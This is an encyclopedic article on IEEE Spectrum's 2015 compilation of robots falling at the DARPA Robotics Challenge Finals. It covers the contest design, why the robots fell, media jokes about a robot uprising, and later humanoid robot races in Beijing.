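# IEEE Spectrum's 2015 video of robots falling at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

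## The contest and the video

*A Compilation of Robots Falling Down at the DARPA Robotics Challenge* is a video that the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published in June 2015. Epstein (2015), in *Watch this now*, put its length at 73 seconds. It shows robots competing in the Finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots held in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funding agency, paid for and ran the event.

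The clips are funny, and many of the people who shared them also found them reassuring. Brad Templeton, who watched the Finals from the stands, wrote in Robohub's *Don’t be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA’s Robotics Challenge* (2015) that most of the public reaction included a statement that nobody need fear robot overlords just yet. Whether the falls justify that conclusion depends partly on what the robots were attempting and how much of it they were deciding for themselves.

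### Why DARPA held the contest

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Radiation made it dangerous for people to go in and assess the damage. Responders sent in robots several times, with little success, according to the preface of Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2018), a volume of reports by the organisers and the teams. Gill Pratt, the DARPA program manager in charge of the contest, recalled in *The DARPA Robotics Challenge* (2013), written with Manzo, that many Japanese citizens knew engineers were developing humanoid robots and asked, "Can't robots help us?"

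DARPA launched the challenge in 2012 to develop robots that could work under human supervision in places built for people, where they would have to handle doors, stairs, vehicles and hand tools. The first round with physical robots, the Trials, followed in December 2013. Andra Keay recounted in Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015) that teams had half an hour for each task and could reset their robots between tasks. Tethers also caught robots that lost their balance. Templeton pointed out that this is why the Trials produced so few good videos of falls.

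DARPA removed the tethers for the Finals. Each robot had to carry its own power and attempt eight tasks in a single run of no more than 60 minutes, with no cables attached. The test was harder and nothing held the robots up, so the sudden rise in falls in 2015 does not mean that the robots had got worse.

The table shows the course as the organisers described it. The last column gives approximate times from IEEE Spectrum's account of the winning run, by the South Korean robot DRC-Hubo.

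| Task | What the robot had to do | DRC-Hubo's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drive | Steer a small utility vehicle around two sets of barriers | just over 1 minute |
| 2. Egress | Get out of the vehicle and reach a marked square | under 4 minutes |
| 3. Door | Open a door with a lever handle and go through | under 2 minutes |
| 4. Valve | Turn a hand-wheel through a full circle | 3 minutes |
| 5. Wall | Pick up a cordless tool and cut a marked circle out of drywall | 11 minutes |
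| 6. Surprise | Pull a lever (5 June) or move a plug between sockets (6 June) | 13.5 minutes |
| 7. Rubble | Cross tilted concrete blocks, or get through loose debris | under 5 minutes |
| 8. Stairs | Climb four steps with a railing on one side only | under 7 minutes |

Every task was worth one point. Teams made one run on each day, DARPA counted the better one, and ties went to the faster team. A team whose robot fell could go onto the course and set it upright, but had to wait at least ten minutes before resuming the run. Style did not affect the score. At least one robot fell out of the vehicle and still got full credit for the egress task, and Keay reported that some robots earned a point because they happened to fall across the finish line.

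Twenty-five teams qualified and 23 competed. The preface to Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma's book gives the number of competitors as 25, but the organisers' chapter in the same book, by Eric Krotkov, Pratt and others, lists 23 teams with a score for each. The Defense Department's news report, Pellerin's *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015), also gives 23.

Three robots completed all eight tasks. DRC-Hubo, from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), finished first in 44 minutes and 28 seconds and won $2 million. The humanoid robot can also kneel and roll on wheels in its knees. Running Man, entered by the Florida research institute IHMC, finished second in 50:26 and won $1 million. CHIMP, a robot with tracks on its limbs from Carnegie Mellon University's Tartan Rescue team, took 55:15 and won $500,000. In informal tests before the event, a person with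 no particular athletic ability completed the course in about two minutes. Thirteen of the 23 teams scored four points or fewer, including four that scored zero.

### Operators in a garage

Each robot relied on human operators, and DARPA (2014) described the challenge as a competition of "human-robot systems" when it announced the Finals. The operators worked from a garage about a quarter of a mile from the course, according to *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*, an account by IWL, the company that supplied the network equipment. They could not see their robot directly, and the rules stopped anyone on the field from telling them how it was doing. They learned about the scene mostly from the robot's cameras and scanners.

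DARPA then made that connection worse on purpose. While a robot was driving, getting out of the vehicle, opening the door or climbing the stairs, it counted as outdoors and could send its operators about 300 million bits of data per second. The other four tasks counted as indoors, where walls would weaken a radio signal. For those, two channels remained:

- A slow two-way line of 9,600 bits per second, always open, which operators used to send commands. Its capacity was about one thirty-thousandth of the fast rate.
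- The fast stream of images and 3D scans from the robot, now only in bursts of one second, with blackouts of up to 30 seconds between them.

The blackouts grew shorter as the hour went on and stopped after about 45 minutes, so even a team relying only on remote control could score indoors.

An operator would study the latest picture, send a command such as "move forward two inches", and wait for the next burst to find out what had happened. To work around the gaps, some teams squeezed a complete scan into a third of a second and sent three every second, so that at least one would fit inside a burst. Templeton attributed much of the slowness on the course to this back-and-forth with the operator in the garage.

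The robots carried out some steps by themselves. In the wall task, DRC-Hubo's operators indicated where to cut, and the robot then moved the drill around the circle on its own. But no team demonstrated full autonomy, and Spenko and colleagues judged that robots generally performed only the simplest actions, such as reaching to grasp a valve, without an operator's direct involvement. They attributed this partly to the contest's design. The blackouts followed a predictable pattern and DARPA did not limit the number of operators, so cautious remote control was a sensible strategy. Templeton thought even the slow line was unrealistically good for a disaster, because it hardly ever went down.

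IWL's staff noticed that the more successful robots tended to use the least data, and took this as a sign of greater autonomy. They may be right, but a well-trained crew with a good control screen would also need less data. Either way, a robot at the Finals was closer to a remote-controlled machine with a few automatic skills than to an independent agent.

### The compilation

Erico Guizzo and Evan Ackerman covered the Finals for IEEE Spectrum. According to Hackaday (2015), the magazine's reporters made the video to go with an article on the falls. Gizmodo Australia featured it in a post that called the first day of the Finals "yesterday", which dates the video to 6 June, while the contest was still going on. The clips therefore almost certainly come from the first day. They cannot include DRC-Hubo's winning run, which included the plug task that DARPA set only on the second day.

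Commenters on Hackaday's post picked out their favourite falls. One robot reaches for the valve, misses and drops to the ground. Two others collapse at the door. In the last clip, a robot shakes violently and tumbles out of the vehicle. Picture captions in Dorn's *An Amusing Compilation of Anthropomorphic Robots Falling Over* identify two more robots that fell: Johnny 05, from the German team Hector, at the door, and IHMC's robot on the rubble. The vehicle and the door were in the outdoor part of the course, where operators had the fast connection, so the blackouts cannot explain the falls there.

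The accompanying article, Guizzo and Ackerman's *DARPA Robotics Challenge*, was more favorable to the robots than the video was. The two reporters wrote that few robots fell at Thursday's dress rehearsal, so they expected falls to be rare on the first day. (HuffPost later wrongly reported that the robots had malfunctioned at the rehearsal.) Then robot after robot fell, some of them several times. Most were fine once people had stood them up and restarted them. IHMC's robot fell twice in its first run and still scored seven points, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) robot stumbled badly out of the vehicle before completing most of the course. Guizzo and Ackerman concluded that it was good for robots to fall at the Finals, because "that's how we're going to make them better."

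Their examples support a slightly different point, that a robot could fall and carry on, though Templeton mentioned one that broke a fluid line in a fall and dropped out. The winning team, KAIST, offers better support for their conclusion. It had practised without safety cables for more than a month before the event, outdoors in a parking lot with rough ground. IEEE Spectrum reported that the team's leader, Jun Ho Oh, told a workshop after the event that operators stay too fearful unless the team removes the safety equipment.

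DARPA made its own reel, which is easy to confuse with IEEE Spectrum's. It was about a minute long, set to the *1812 Overture*, and titled *A Celebration of Risk (a.k.a., Robots Take a Spill)*. Keay called it "brilliant PR", and CBS News' *The unexpected pleasure of watching robots fall down* presented it as entertainment. Templeton preferred DARPA's reel to IEEE Spectrum's because it at least let viewers hear a little of the audience.

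### What the editing leaves out

The video is a more biased sample than most blooper reels. On the first day alone, 23 robots had up to an hour each on the course. The organisers counted 14 falls in official runs that day and 12 the next. Spectators spent most of their time waiting. A robot might take one step a minute or stand in front of a task for several minutes, and after a bad fall people rushed in with a gantry to hoist it upright. Popular Science's *For Autonomous Robots, The School of Hard Knocks Is In Session* described the Finals as impossible to watch without frustration, because the tasks are so simple for a person.

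The video also leaves out the successes. DARPA's *Robots Elicit Cheers, Gasps and Groans* (2015), a report on the first day, describes crowds cheering when a robot took a power tool off a shelf and cut a hole in a wall with it. CHIMP scored all eight points that day. The clips also give no sign that there were people in a garage. In a Robohub preview of the event, Pratt urged the public to look past the robots and think about the "very sporadic, very degraded communication between people and machines". A video of falling robots cannot show that communication, which he considered the most important aspect of the competition.

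Templeton compared the cries from the stands when a robot fell to those at a figure-skating event when a skater goes down. DARPA reported that some robots twitched for a few moments after falling, that spectators groaned, and that a reporter later asked, "Is the MIT robot okay?"

Pratt found this sympathy remarkable. At a media briefing quoted in Guizzo and Ackerman's article, he attributed it to people's habit of anthropomorphizing robots. "It's a pile of aluminum and copper wire and software," he said. "I don't cheer for my laptop." Yet when a robot fell, everyone felt terrible, as if it had been hurt. The laptop comparison suggests that having a body makes the difference. The body does not seem to need a human shape, because Keay thought RoboSimian, a four-limbed robot from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, pleased the crowd as well as the humanoids did. Some of the cheering was also for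 the engineers.

By the end of the second day, Pratt had drawn a larger lesson from the spectators' reactions. He told the press that one might expect big metal machines to fill people with fear and anxiety, yet the crowd had groaned in sympathy when robots fell and cheered for every point. He thought this might be among the most important things to come out of the contest, as a hint that robots could "help connect people to one another", Pellerin reported. This is a generous reading, because the audience was already friendly enough to spend a day watching rescue robots, and it watched from a grandstand while the machines moved slowly below.

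## How the video became an answer to fears of a robot uprising

Most people who saw the falls watched them online, in a video about a minute long. The clips fit a joke people were already making about robots.

### The joke before the video

Before the Finals, Randall Munroe, who draws the web comic xkcd and once worked on robots at NASA, had already made the joke in detail in *Robot Apocalypse*. A reader had asked how long humanity would last in a robot apocalypse, and he replied that the revolt would end quickly because robots "never, ever work right."

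He assumed that no technology would improve and that every existing machine would turn on people. Laboratory robots would leap off their benches, find the door, crash into it and fall over. Those able to turn a doorknob would struggle with the rubber threshold. Hours later, people would find most of them in nearby bathrooms, attacking paper towel dispensers. Phones would try to vibrate off tables onto people's toes. Military drones would be dangerous, but only until they ran out of fuel and missiles.

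Munroe's last case, the nuclear arsenal, is much less comforting. Launching the weapons takes people, but computers pass on and display information at every level of the decision. In his scenario, those computers could pass on false information, and some of the people would obey a false order. But Munroe also points out that nuclear explosions produce electromagnetic pulses that destroy electronics, so machines trying to survive would have a reason not to launch.

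The laboratory robots in Munroe's answer fail because they have to get through a door, while the computers in his nuclear case do not have to move. The captions that writers gave the falling robots in 2015 resemble the part about laboratory robots, but none includes anything like the nuclear case.

### Warnings about AI, pictures of robots

The video came out during a wave of public alarm about AI. In October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an MIT symposium that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind (Kedmey, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, 2014). That December the physicist Stephen Hawking said in an interview that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" (BBC, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*).

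Both men then signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, dates the letter to 11 January 2015 and says over 70 scientists and safety researchers signed it. They included all three co-founders of Google DeepMind. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. It describes the potential benefits of AI as huge and calls for research on how to gain them while avoiding the pitfalls.

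Some news outlets nevertheless covered the letter as a warning of doom. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked that coverage and quoted Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter. Selman said the popular press always focused on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks, and that this was "not that big of a worry for us." The magazine soon added a note, after Musk committed $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial, in which the writer admitted underplaying the institute's interest in superintelligence.

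The same article criticized headlines that conjured up "skeletal androids stomping human skulls underfoot." Such headlines probably helped the falling robots seem like an answer to Musk's and Hawking's warnings. The two men had talked about artificial intelligence, but many readers saw their warnings alongside images from the Terminator films, and a humanoid robot toppling out of a car makes those images look silly.

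Film and television also fed fears of a robot uprising. In a June 2015 essay, Nick Dalton addressed readers unsettled by Channel 4's new robot drama *Humans*, Hawking and Musk, or the robot armies in *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. He told them all to watch footage from the DARPA Robotics Challenge immediately. Scientific American reprinted the essay as *System Crashes Will Forestall the Robot Apocalypse*.

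### How far the video spread

Atkeson, Babu and colleagues report in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that IEEE Spectrum's compilation drew 1.4 million views in its first month, compared with 140,000 for DARPA's own reel. They had a stake in the event, having entered a robot that got through both days of the Finals without falling. They complained that the dominant messages from the event were superficial ("robots are slow, robots fall down") and that both videos had wasted a chance to mix bloopers with something more substantial. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* (2015) was unsympathetic to the robots, but similarly said that the biggest news from the contest seemed to be "a parade of GIFs of robots falling."

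The magazine's own readers showed more interest in how the winning robot succeeded than in the falls. Guizzo and Ackerman (2020), in *Our Most-Read Robot Stories of the Last Decade*, ranked IEEE Spectrum's robotics posts by page views. Their explanation of how DRC-Hubo won came 25th, and the post with the falls came 62nd. The video of the falls seems to have spread mainly on other people's pages, with captions those people wrote.

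### "Not yet"

People were joking about a robot uprising from the first day. Engadget's *We're not doomed*, posted on 5 June while robots were still on the course, recommended a clip of falls to anyone nervous about robots that run, jump and wield swords, and concluded that "the robot apocalypse is not here yet." Engadget did not say who made the clip, and IEEE Spectrum dates its own post to 6 June, so this may have been different footage.

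Digital Trends credited the video to IEEE just after the Finals. Mogg's *The robot apocalypse is a ways off* joked only in its headline and was mostly about how difficult the engineering was. The Escapist wrote a week after the event that "we probably don't need to be concerned just yet". Hackaday, which did not cover the video until 23 August, wrote that people were probably safe from the Terminator "for at least a couple of years."

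Two of the six outlets left out the "yet". Trusted Reviews' *DARPA Robotics Challenge results in AI You've Been Framed*, from the week of the Finals, offered the video to "calm your nerves" about the coming uprising and added that the rise of the machines "doesn't look so menacing now." Forces News, the British military news service, ran *Skynet?*, whose full headline includes the answer "Hardly". (Skynet is the military computer system that turns on humanity in the Terminator films.) That page has no date and credits its pictures to DARPA, so it may be about DARPA's reel rather than IEEE Spectrum's video. None of the six outlets claimed that robots would never be dangerous.

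The reassurance that robots are not a threat "yet" weakens as robots improve, and several writers saw this straight away. Engadget added an update after Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP picked itself up from a fall, saying "we may have laughed too soon." Fortune (2015) introduced the falls on 8 June and followed them with "Laugh while you can." Both Fortune and Hackaday mentioned DARPA's earlier races for driverless cars. Hackaday noted that no team finished the 2004 race, but five finished a year later.

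Most of this was plainly comedy. Engadget imagined a robot that would one day step out of a vehicle well enough to "subjugate squishy organic lifeforms". The Escapist's post is harder to classify. Its writer admitted to enjoying jokes about the robot apocalypse, but argued "in all honesty" that robots were still some time away from being self-sufficient enough to destroy everyone, and that the Finals had proved this "fairly conclusively". The post ended by joking that the robots were falling over to win human sympathy before the uprising.

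The claim about self-sufficiency was right for the robots at Pomona, but the crew of operators in the garage was better evidence for it than the falls. A robot can stay upright and still depend on people for every decision, or fall while acting on its own.

These captions are examples, and nobody appears to have counted how often people used the video as reassurance. The number of views doesn't measure this, because someone can laugh at a falling robot without thinking about an uprising. Gizmodo Australia shared the video with no such joke. Templeton wrote on Robohub that most of the public reaction included the reassurance, but this was the impression of one well-informed spectator, who was arguing against it by pointing to the robots' progress. Still, writers at several outlets made much the same joke within about a week, so it must have come easily.

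### A physicist's answer to a pupil

At least one scientist sincerely used the contest to answer fears of a robot uprising. On 16 June 2015 a pupil asked researchers on *I'm a Scientist*, a British question-and-answer website for schoolchildren, whether robots would rule the world. Dewey, Meyers and Cartwright each replied (*Do you think robots will rule the world?*, 2015).

Susan Cartwright, a physicist, wrote "Not for a while yet" and cited the DARPA Robotics Challenge as evidence. She pointed out how few of the robots had managed every task, despite $3.5 million in prizes. The pupil could watch the "less than impressive efforts on YouTube". She did not say which video she meant, but her argument rested on the results of all 23 teams, which are much better evidence than a minute of selected falls.

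She then moved from robots that struggled with stairs to artificial intelligence in general. She wrote that it is not hard to design a machine that does well in a very limited setting, such as a chess match, but that the real world is much harder. She allowed that artificial intelligence might one day surpass natural intelligence, but said people had been talking about that for a long time, "and it's not happening." The contest supports her point about robots, but it tested no AI outside a robot's body, so her broader claim about AI needs separate support.

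The other two scientists, Rebecca Dewey and Josh Meyers, answered that robots could rule the world, Dewey "if we're careless" and Meyers if people allowed them to. Neither mentioned what robots could do in 2015. If the danger lies in human carelessness, the robots' poor scores at Pomona give people more time to take care but don't remove the danger.

### Just close the door

The most practical reassurance was that robots had trouble with doors. Munroe's laboratory robots had crashed into one, and Dalton ended the essay by remarking that shutting the door seemed a very effective way to keep robots out.

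In November 2017 the advice appeared in the Wall Street Journal. Daniela Hernandez's article, republished by Fox Business as *How to Survive a Robot Apocalypse*, has the subtitle "Just Close the Door". Hernandez described how robots at a government-sponsored contest could not get past an unlocked door. One opened it, but a breeze kept blowing it shut before the robot could go through. Krotkov, one of the organisers who later wrote up the Finals, said that in a robot apocalypse, "that's how you keep them out of your house."

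By then the falls at Pomona were more than two years old, but Hernandez also described newer failures. At the AI company OpenAI, a robot arm trying to pick up a block of wood rammed the table instead. A security robot in Washington had tumbled down some steps into a fountain that summer. For now, she wrote, the danger from robots was accidents rather than a takeover. One laboratory in San Francisco made its staff list every way someone could get hurt before they worked with a robot, and its researchers had once had to shut down a robot welder that was spewing hot metal. These examples count against the headline, because the clumsiness that may keep robots from taking over also makes them dangerous to anyone nearby.

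The advice about doors became outdated three months later. In February 2018 Boston Dynamics, a company known for its walking robots, released a video called "Hey Buddy, Can You Give Me a Hand?" Fox News' *Boston Dynamics' latest robot can open doors* (2018) describes a four-legged SpotMini robot that walks up to a closed door and stops. A second SpotMini, with an arm, then takes hold of the handle and opens the door.

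Meyer (2018), in *Boston Dynamics’ Latest Scary Robot Opens Doors for Its Friends*, wrote that anyone counting on doors as a defence was "fresh out of luck." The Philadelphia Inquirer's *People freaked out after robot dogs opened a door* (2018) compared the scene to the Velociraptors getting into the kitchen in *Jurassic Park*. TechRadar's *The Boston Dynamics robot has learned how to open doors* included the heading "No barrier between us and Skynet", although the writer added that most of the talk of doom was tongue-in-cheek.

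The video of the robot opening a door had more than four million views in its first day, according to explain xkcd's *1955*, a page in a fan-written guide to Munroe's comics. The page also notes that the robot had undercut Munroe's old point about doors. In Munroe's comic about the reaction, one character observes that people see a robot open a door and instantly assume they are in mortal peril. In the text attached to the comic, Munroe recommends being nervous about "the people with the resources to build them" instead.

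The alarm in 2018 was no better founded than the earlier comfort. Meyer pointed out that nobody could tell from the footage how much a person was controlling the robots, which is also true of the clips from Pomona. A robot that can pull down a door handle is also still very far from being able to take over anything. But people could no longer take comfort from the idea that robots couldn't open doors.

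### Later falls

People kept making the joke anyway, although not every fall caught on. In the summer of 2017 Atlas, a Boston Dynamics humanoid, tripped over a light projector and fell off a stage while a person was steering it. The footage went mostly unnoticed for a month. The Next Web's *Boston Dynamics’ robot fell off stage and the internet totally missed it* (2017) described this as puzzling, because "the internet loves robot fails."

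Meduza's *Russia's AI robot stumbles and falls on its face in debut appearance* (2025) reported on the November 2025 unveiling in Moscow of AIdol, Russia's first humanoid robot to incorporate AI. The robot hobbled on stage to the theme from *Rocky*, tried to wave and fell over. The website of the American radio station WAPL announced that humanity was safe from Skynet, "at least for now". Engadget had written almost exactly the same thing ten years earlier.

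A robot collapsed during a demonstration by the chipmaker Qualcomm in July 2026. TechRadar's *This hilarious robot collapse reminds me that robot development is nowhere near...* treated the clip as evidence about the state of the technology, without mentioning an uprising, and compared the robot with a far more impressive one running Google DeepMind's software.

The World Humanoid Robot Games took place in Beijing a month later. One robot lost its balance with a 15-kilogram barbell and slammed into the judges' table. Another ran into a safety mat at the end of a 100-metre race and caught fire. MacNeill (2026), in *Why We Love Watching Robots Fail*, found such scenes "deeply reassuring" because they made the day when robots overtake people feel further off, but in the same passage called that "a highly unintelligent thing to think." A robot at the same games had run the 100 metres in 8.86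 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record, and MacNeill did not expect the fun to last.

According to MacNeill, people enjoy the clips because laughing at someone else's misfortune brings them together, in this case as a species against robots. If that is right, the clips can comfort people who do not think the falls prove anything, and people may still laugh at them after a robot opens a door or outruns a sprinter.

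## What the falls show about robots

The Atlas humanoids, which several teams used, balanced automatically. Their falls often began with a problem other than balance, such as a mistaken command or a software bug, although the compilation can make the robots of 2015 look unable to stay upright.

### Why the robots fell

After the Finals, Christopher Atkeson and other members of Team WPI-CMU, a joint entry from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, asked the teams what had gone wrong in their runs. They combined the teams' answers with their own review of the videos. Because participation was voluntary and teams described their own failures, the study can't show what share of the falls each cause accounts for. But the teams reported many embarrassing mistakes, which they had little reason to make up.

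One aim was to settle an argument at Carnegie Mellon, which contributed to two entries. CHIMP's operators tried to go as fast as possible, and CHIMP fell. The WPI-CMU operators went so slowly that their first run ended about 30 seconds before the time limit, and their robot stayed upright. Some people claimed that CHIMP would also have stayed upright at that pace.

Atkeson's group found no evidence that any robot fell because it was moving too fast, but hurrying did affect the people running the robots. All top six teams made major operator errors that led to a fall, a long delay, a failed task or a rescue by people on the course. The group had expected the robots to be the problem but concluded that the operators were, although it also credited the operators with what the robots did well.

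IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU had all tested their robots at length, in simulation and on copies of the course, but still had software bugs that caused falls or poor performance. One bug contributed to a fall by IHMC's robot on the stairs. Small errors and changes in equipment also caused problems. The Japanese team AIST-NEDO's robot fell as it came off the rubble because its estimate of the ground's height was wrong by 4 cm. Even the winning team, KAIST, had trouble because the drill bit at the Finals was slightly longer than the one they had practised with.

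No robot held the stair railing, put a hand on the wall while crossing the rubble or steadied itself on the door frame. "Even drunk people are smart enough to use nearby supports," Atkeson's group wrote. A hand on a rail makes a robot steadier. The main obstacle is that each new point of contact changes the equations the robot's software has to solve, and the changeover can produce a sudden jerk. For IHMC, faulty sensors in the robot's wrists were another obstacle, because they made it difficult to control how hard the arms pushed.

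No two-legged robot that fell got up again. Atlas was too top-heavy and its arms were too weak, and Atkeson's group compared it to a Tyrannosaurus rex. They argued that engineers should design robots from the start to survive and recover from falls, with lighter bodies and soft padding.

This supports part of the reassurance. A robot that a 4 cm error can topple, and that stays down until people fetch a hoist, could not have taken part in an uprising in 2015. It could still have hurt someone, since the WPI-CMU team could not touch their robot without two emergency stops and rubber gloves to protect them from 480-volt shocks. None of the listed causes is a permanent limit on what robots can do, as one team had already shown with the same model.

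### The capture point

A standing robot can push on the ground only through its feet. To work out whether it can stay up, engineers often treat it as a single weight on top of a light leg, like a broom balanced on a palm. The weight speeds up as it tips away from the point where the foot is pressing. What matters is therefore how fast the weight is moving as well as where it is, and engineers combine the two in the capture point, the spot where the robot must put its foot to come to a stop:

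capture point = x + v / √(g/h)

Here x is the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass, v is its horizontal speed, h is its height above the ground and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². If the capture point is under the foot, the robot can stop by shifting its centre of pressure there. If it is beyond the edge of the foot, the robot has to take a step or grab something.

Suppose a robot's centre of mass is 1 m high and the tip of its toe is 11 cm further forward. The square root is then about 3.1 per second. If the robot drifts forward at 0.3 m/s, its capture point is about 10 cm ahead, just inside the toe, and it can stop without moving its feet. At 0.4 m/s the capture point is about 13 cm ahead, past the toe. Even if the robot presses down on its toes as hard as it can, the gap between toe and capture point then doubles roughly every fifth of a second, growing from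 under 2 cm to about 40 cm in one second. At the start, the centre of mass is still above the foot, so the robot may look stable. An operator a quarter of a mile away, waiting for the next picture, could not react in time.

The WPI-CMU team therefore used software to detect when the robot might fall. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues explain in *No Falls, No Resets* that the ordinary capture point leaves out outside forces, such as a wall pushing back against a drill. Their software estimated that force and adjusted the capture point to match. For the invented robot above, a steady forward push equal to 5% of its weight would move the point 5 cm forward. Whenever the corrected point left a safe zone inside the outline of the feet, the software froze the robot's arms but kept it balancing, and an operator then decided what to do.

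In WPI-CMU's second run, the robot's right forearm broke just as it began to cut the drywall, wedging the drill into the wall and pushing the robot backwards. The software stopped the movement and an operator recovered the robot. The team says the system prevented two falls at the Finals. On the first day, it was the operators who noticed that the robot had put one foot down across two concrete blocks. They stopped it and found a way out. WPI-CMU finished with 14 of a possible 16 points over the two days, with no falls and no rescues. The trade-off was speed, since the robot took one 40 cm step every four seconds.

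IHMC had a simpler alarm that beeped when the capture point was about 2 cm off and stopped the robot's arms at 4 cm. But the alarm was for work with the arms, and IHMC's robot fell on the rubble and the stairs. Predicting a fall is harder while a robot is walking, because the capture point moves a lot even when nothing is wrong.

### CHIMP gets up

Before the Finals, Gill Pratt had cited the 443-pound CHIMP as an example of a robot that essentially could not fall. On the first day, it opened the door and, with its arms still stretched out in front, rolled onto a floor that sloped two or three degrees more than the ground outside. It toppled against the door frame.

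CHIMP had an automatic routine for getting up, but the routine could not work with the robot wedged at that angle. IEEE Spectrum reported that the operators moved its limbs by remote control until it flopped onto its belly, and the routine then got it up. Because no one had touched CHIMP, it avoided the ten-minute penalty, and it was the only robot to get full marks that day.

Erik Sofge, who wrote the Popular Science article calling the contest a bust, treated CHIMP as the only exception in an embarrassing event. He complained mainly about the course. In 2012 DARPA had described robots climbing a ladder, connecting a hose and breaking through a concrete wall. By 2015 they had to climb four stairs, move a plug held in place by magnets and cut a small hole in drywall. DARPA had also dropped its plan to make robots get up by themselves. Sofge wanted another contest in which every robot had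 to fall, so that teams would have to build tougher machines.

Brad Templeton was more hopeful on Robohub, where he told readers to look at the trend. At the Trials 18 months earlier, people had controlled far more of what the robots did. This is a fair point about progress, but the Trials were a low standard for comparison, and two events are weak evidence of a trend.

Atkeson's group were about as harsh as Sofge on the state of the field. They wrote that roboticists had made many convincing videos of their machines, but that most robots did badly when somebody else controlled the test. They also thought the compilations should have explained the failures. Knowing that a robot fell because of a wrong command or a 4 cm error gives viewers some idea of how soon engineers might fix the problem, and therefore how long the reassuring "not yet" might last.

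### The driverless-car comparison

Several writers based their guesses on DARPA's driverless-car races, which went from no finishers in 2004 to five in 2005. The finisher counts understate the improvement, because the best vehicle in 2004 hit a boulder seven and a half miles into a 150-mile course, and the 2005 race had more obstacles. By 2007, driverless cars were dealing with traffic in a mock city. Kedmey and Fitzpatrick (2015), in *Watch the world’s most nimble robots suffer spectacular faceplants*, added that Google's driverless cars had been in only 13 minor accidents in six years, all of which Google blamed on human error.

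The comparison was right that robots would improve, but too optimistic about how fast. A car doesn't have to balance or use hands, and driving on a road involves much less variety than working in a building. Humanoid robots did not make the kind of advance in 2016 that driverless cars made in 2005. Ten years after Pomona, most of the robots in a much-publicised race in Beijing still failed to finish.

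### Races in Beijing

That race was a half-marathon in April 2025. Only six of the 21 robots finished, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record*, and many fell, lost their heads or spun out of control. 闫 (2026) recalled in *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* that operators had to guide the robots the whole way.

A year later Lightning, a robot made by the Chinese phone company Honor, won the same event in a faster time than any human has run the distance. Results at the World Humanoid Robot Games improved just as sharply between 2025 and 2026. The table lists the half-marathon times and the Games results from Global Times' *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and has a reason to favor good news about Chinese robots, but foreign reporters also covered the main records.

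| Event | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 m | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3:26 |
| Half-marathon (winner) | 2:40:42 | 50:26 | 57:20 |

People were still steering many of these robots. In the 2026 half-marathon, 47 of 102 teams finished, 29 by remote control and 18 autonomously, according to Globeistan's *Humanoid robot wins half marathon*. A remote-controlled Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48:19, but the scoring favoured autonomy and the self-navigating Lightning won the title. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) gives both robots' times. At the Games in August, a referee told Global Times that more robots were competing autonomously than the year before, especially in the running events.

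Even the autonomous runners followed a route their teams had mapped and rehearsed, with support crews behind them. Alan Fern, who trains walking robots at Oregon State University, called this "specialized autonomy" in Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026). He would have been more impressed by a robot that could find its way through a crowded market it had never seen. He attributed the faster times to engineering and investment rather than a scientific advance. Better cooling helped a lot, since motors overheat on long runs.

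Robots still fall. During the half-marathon, a Lightning crashed into a barricade, fell and waited for its handlers to stand it up, much like the robots at Pomona. At the Games, some robots collapsed as soon as the starting pistol fired. Tang Jian, the chief technology officer of the centre that built the 100-metre champion, gave today's humanoids 60 out of 100 in Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026). There are also signs of better balance. *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that tripped over a fallen rival in the 400 metres, corrected its posture within seconds and still ran the time in the table. In 2015, such a trip would almost certainly have ended in a fall.

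The relay shows how much harder it is for robots to work together than to run. Only one team completed the 4 × 100 metres, in 4 minutes and 11 seconds, while four runs at the record pace would take about 35 seconds. A team member said handing over the baton was among the hardest parts because two large robots can easily collide on a narrow track.

Robots also have trouble stopping, which counts against the idea that clumsy robots are harmless. The 100-metre champion averaged about 26 miles per hour and then ran into a padded barrier, as did several others. Staff used fire extinguishers on sparking machines and carried almost all of the runners away on stretchers, according to ABC News' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026). A humanoid robot in 2015 was mainly a danger to people standing next to it, but one that can outrun everybody and cannot brake is a danger to anyone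 in front of it. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, made a similar complaint about the half-marathon, telling Scientific American that the performance "shows no safety at all".

Brooks also warned against assuming that a robot that does one thing well has the general ability of a person who can do it. People can make the same mistake about failures. Someone who watched a robot fall at a door in 2015 could easily have concluded that it was bad at everything, but some of the robots that fell this way could drive.

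### Factories and homes

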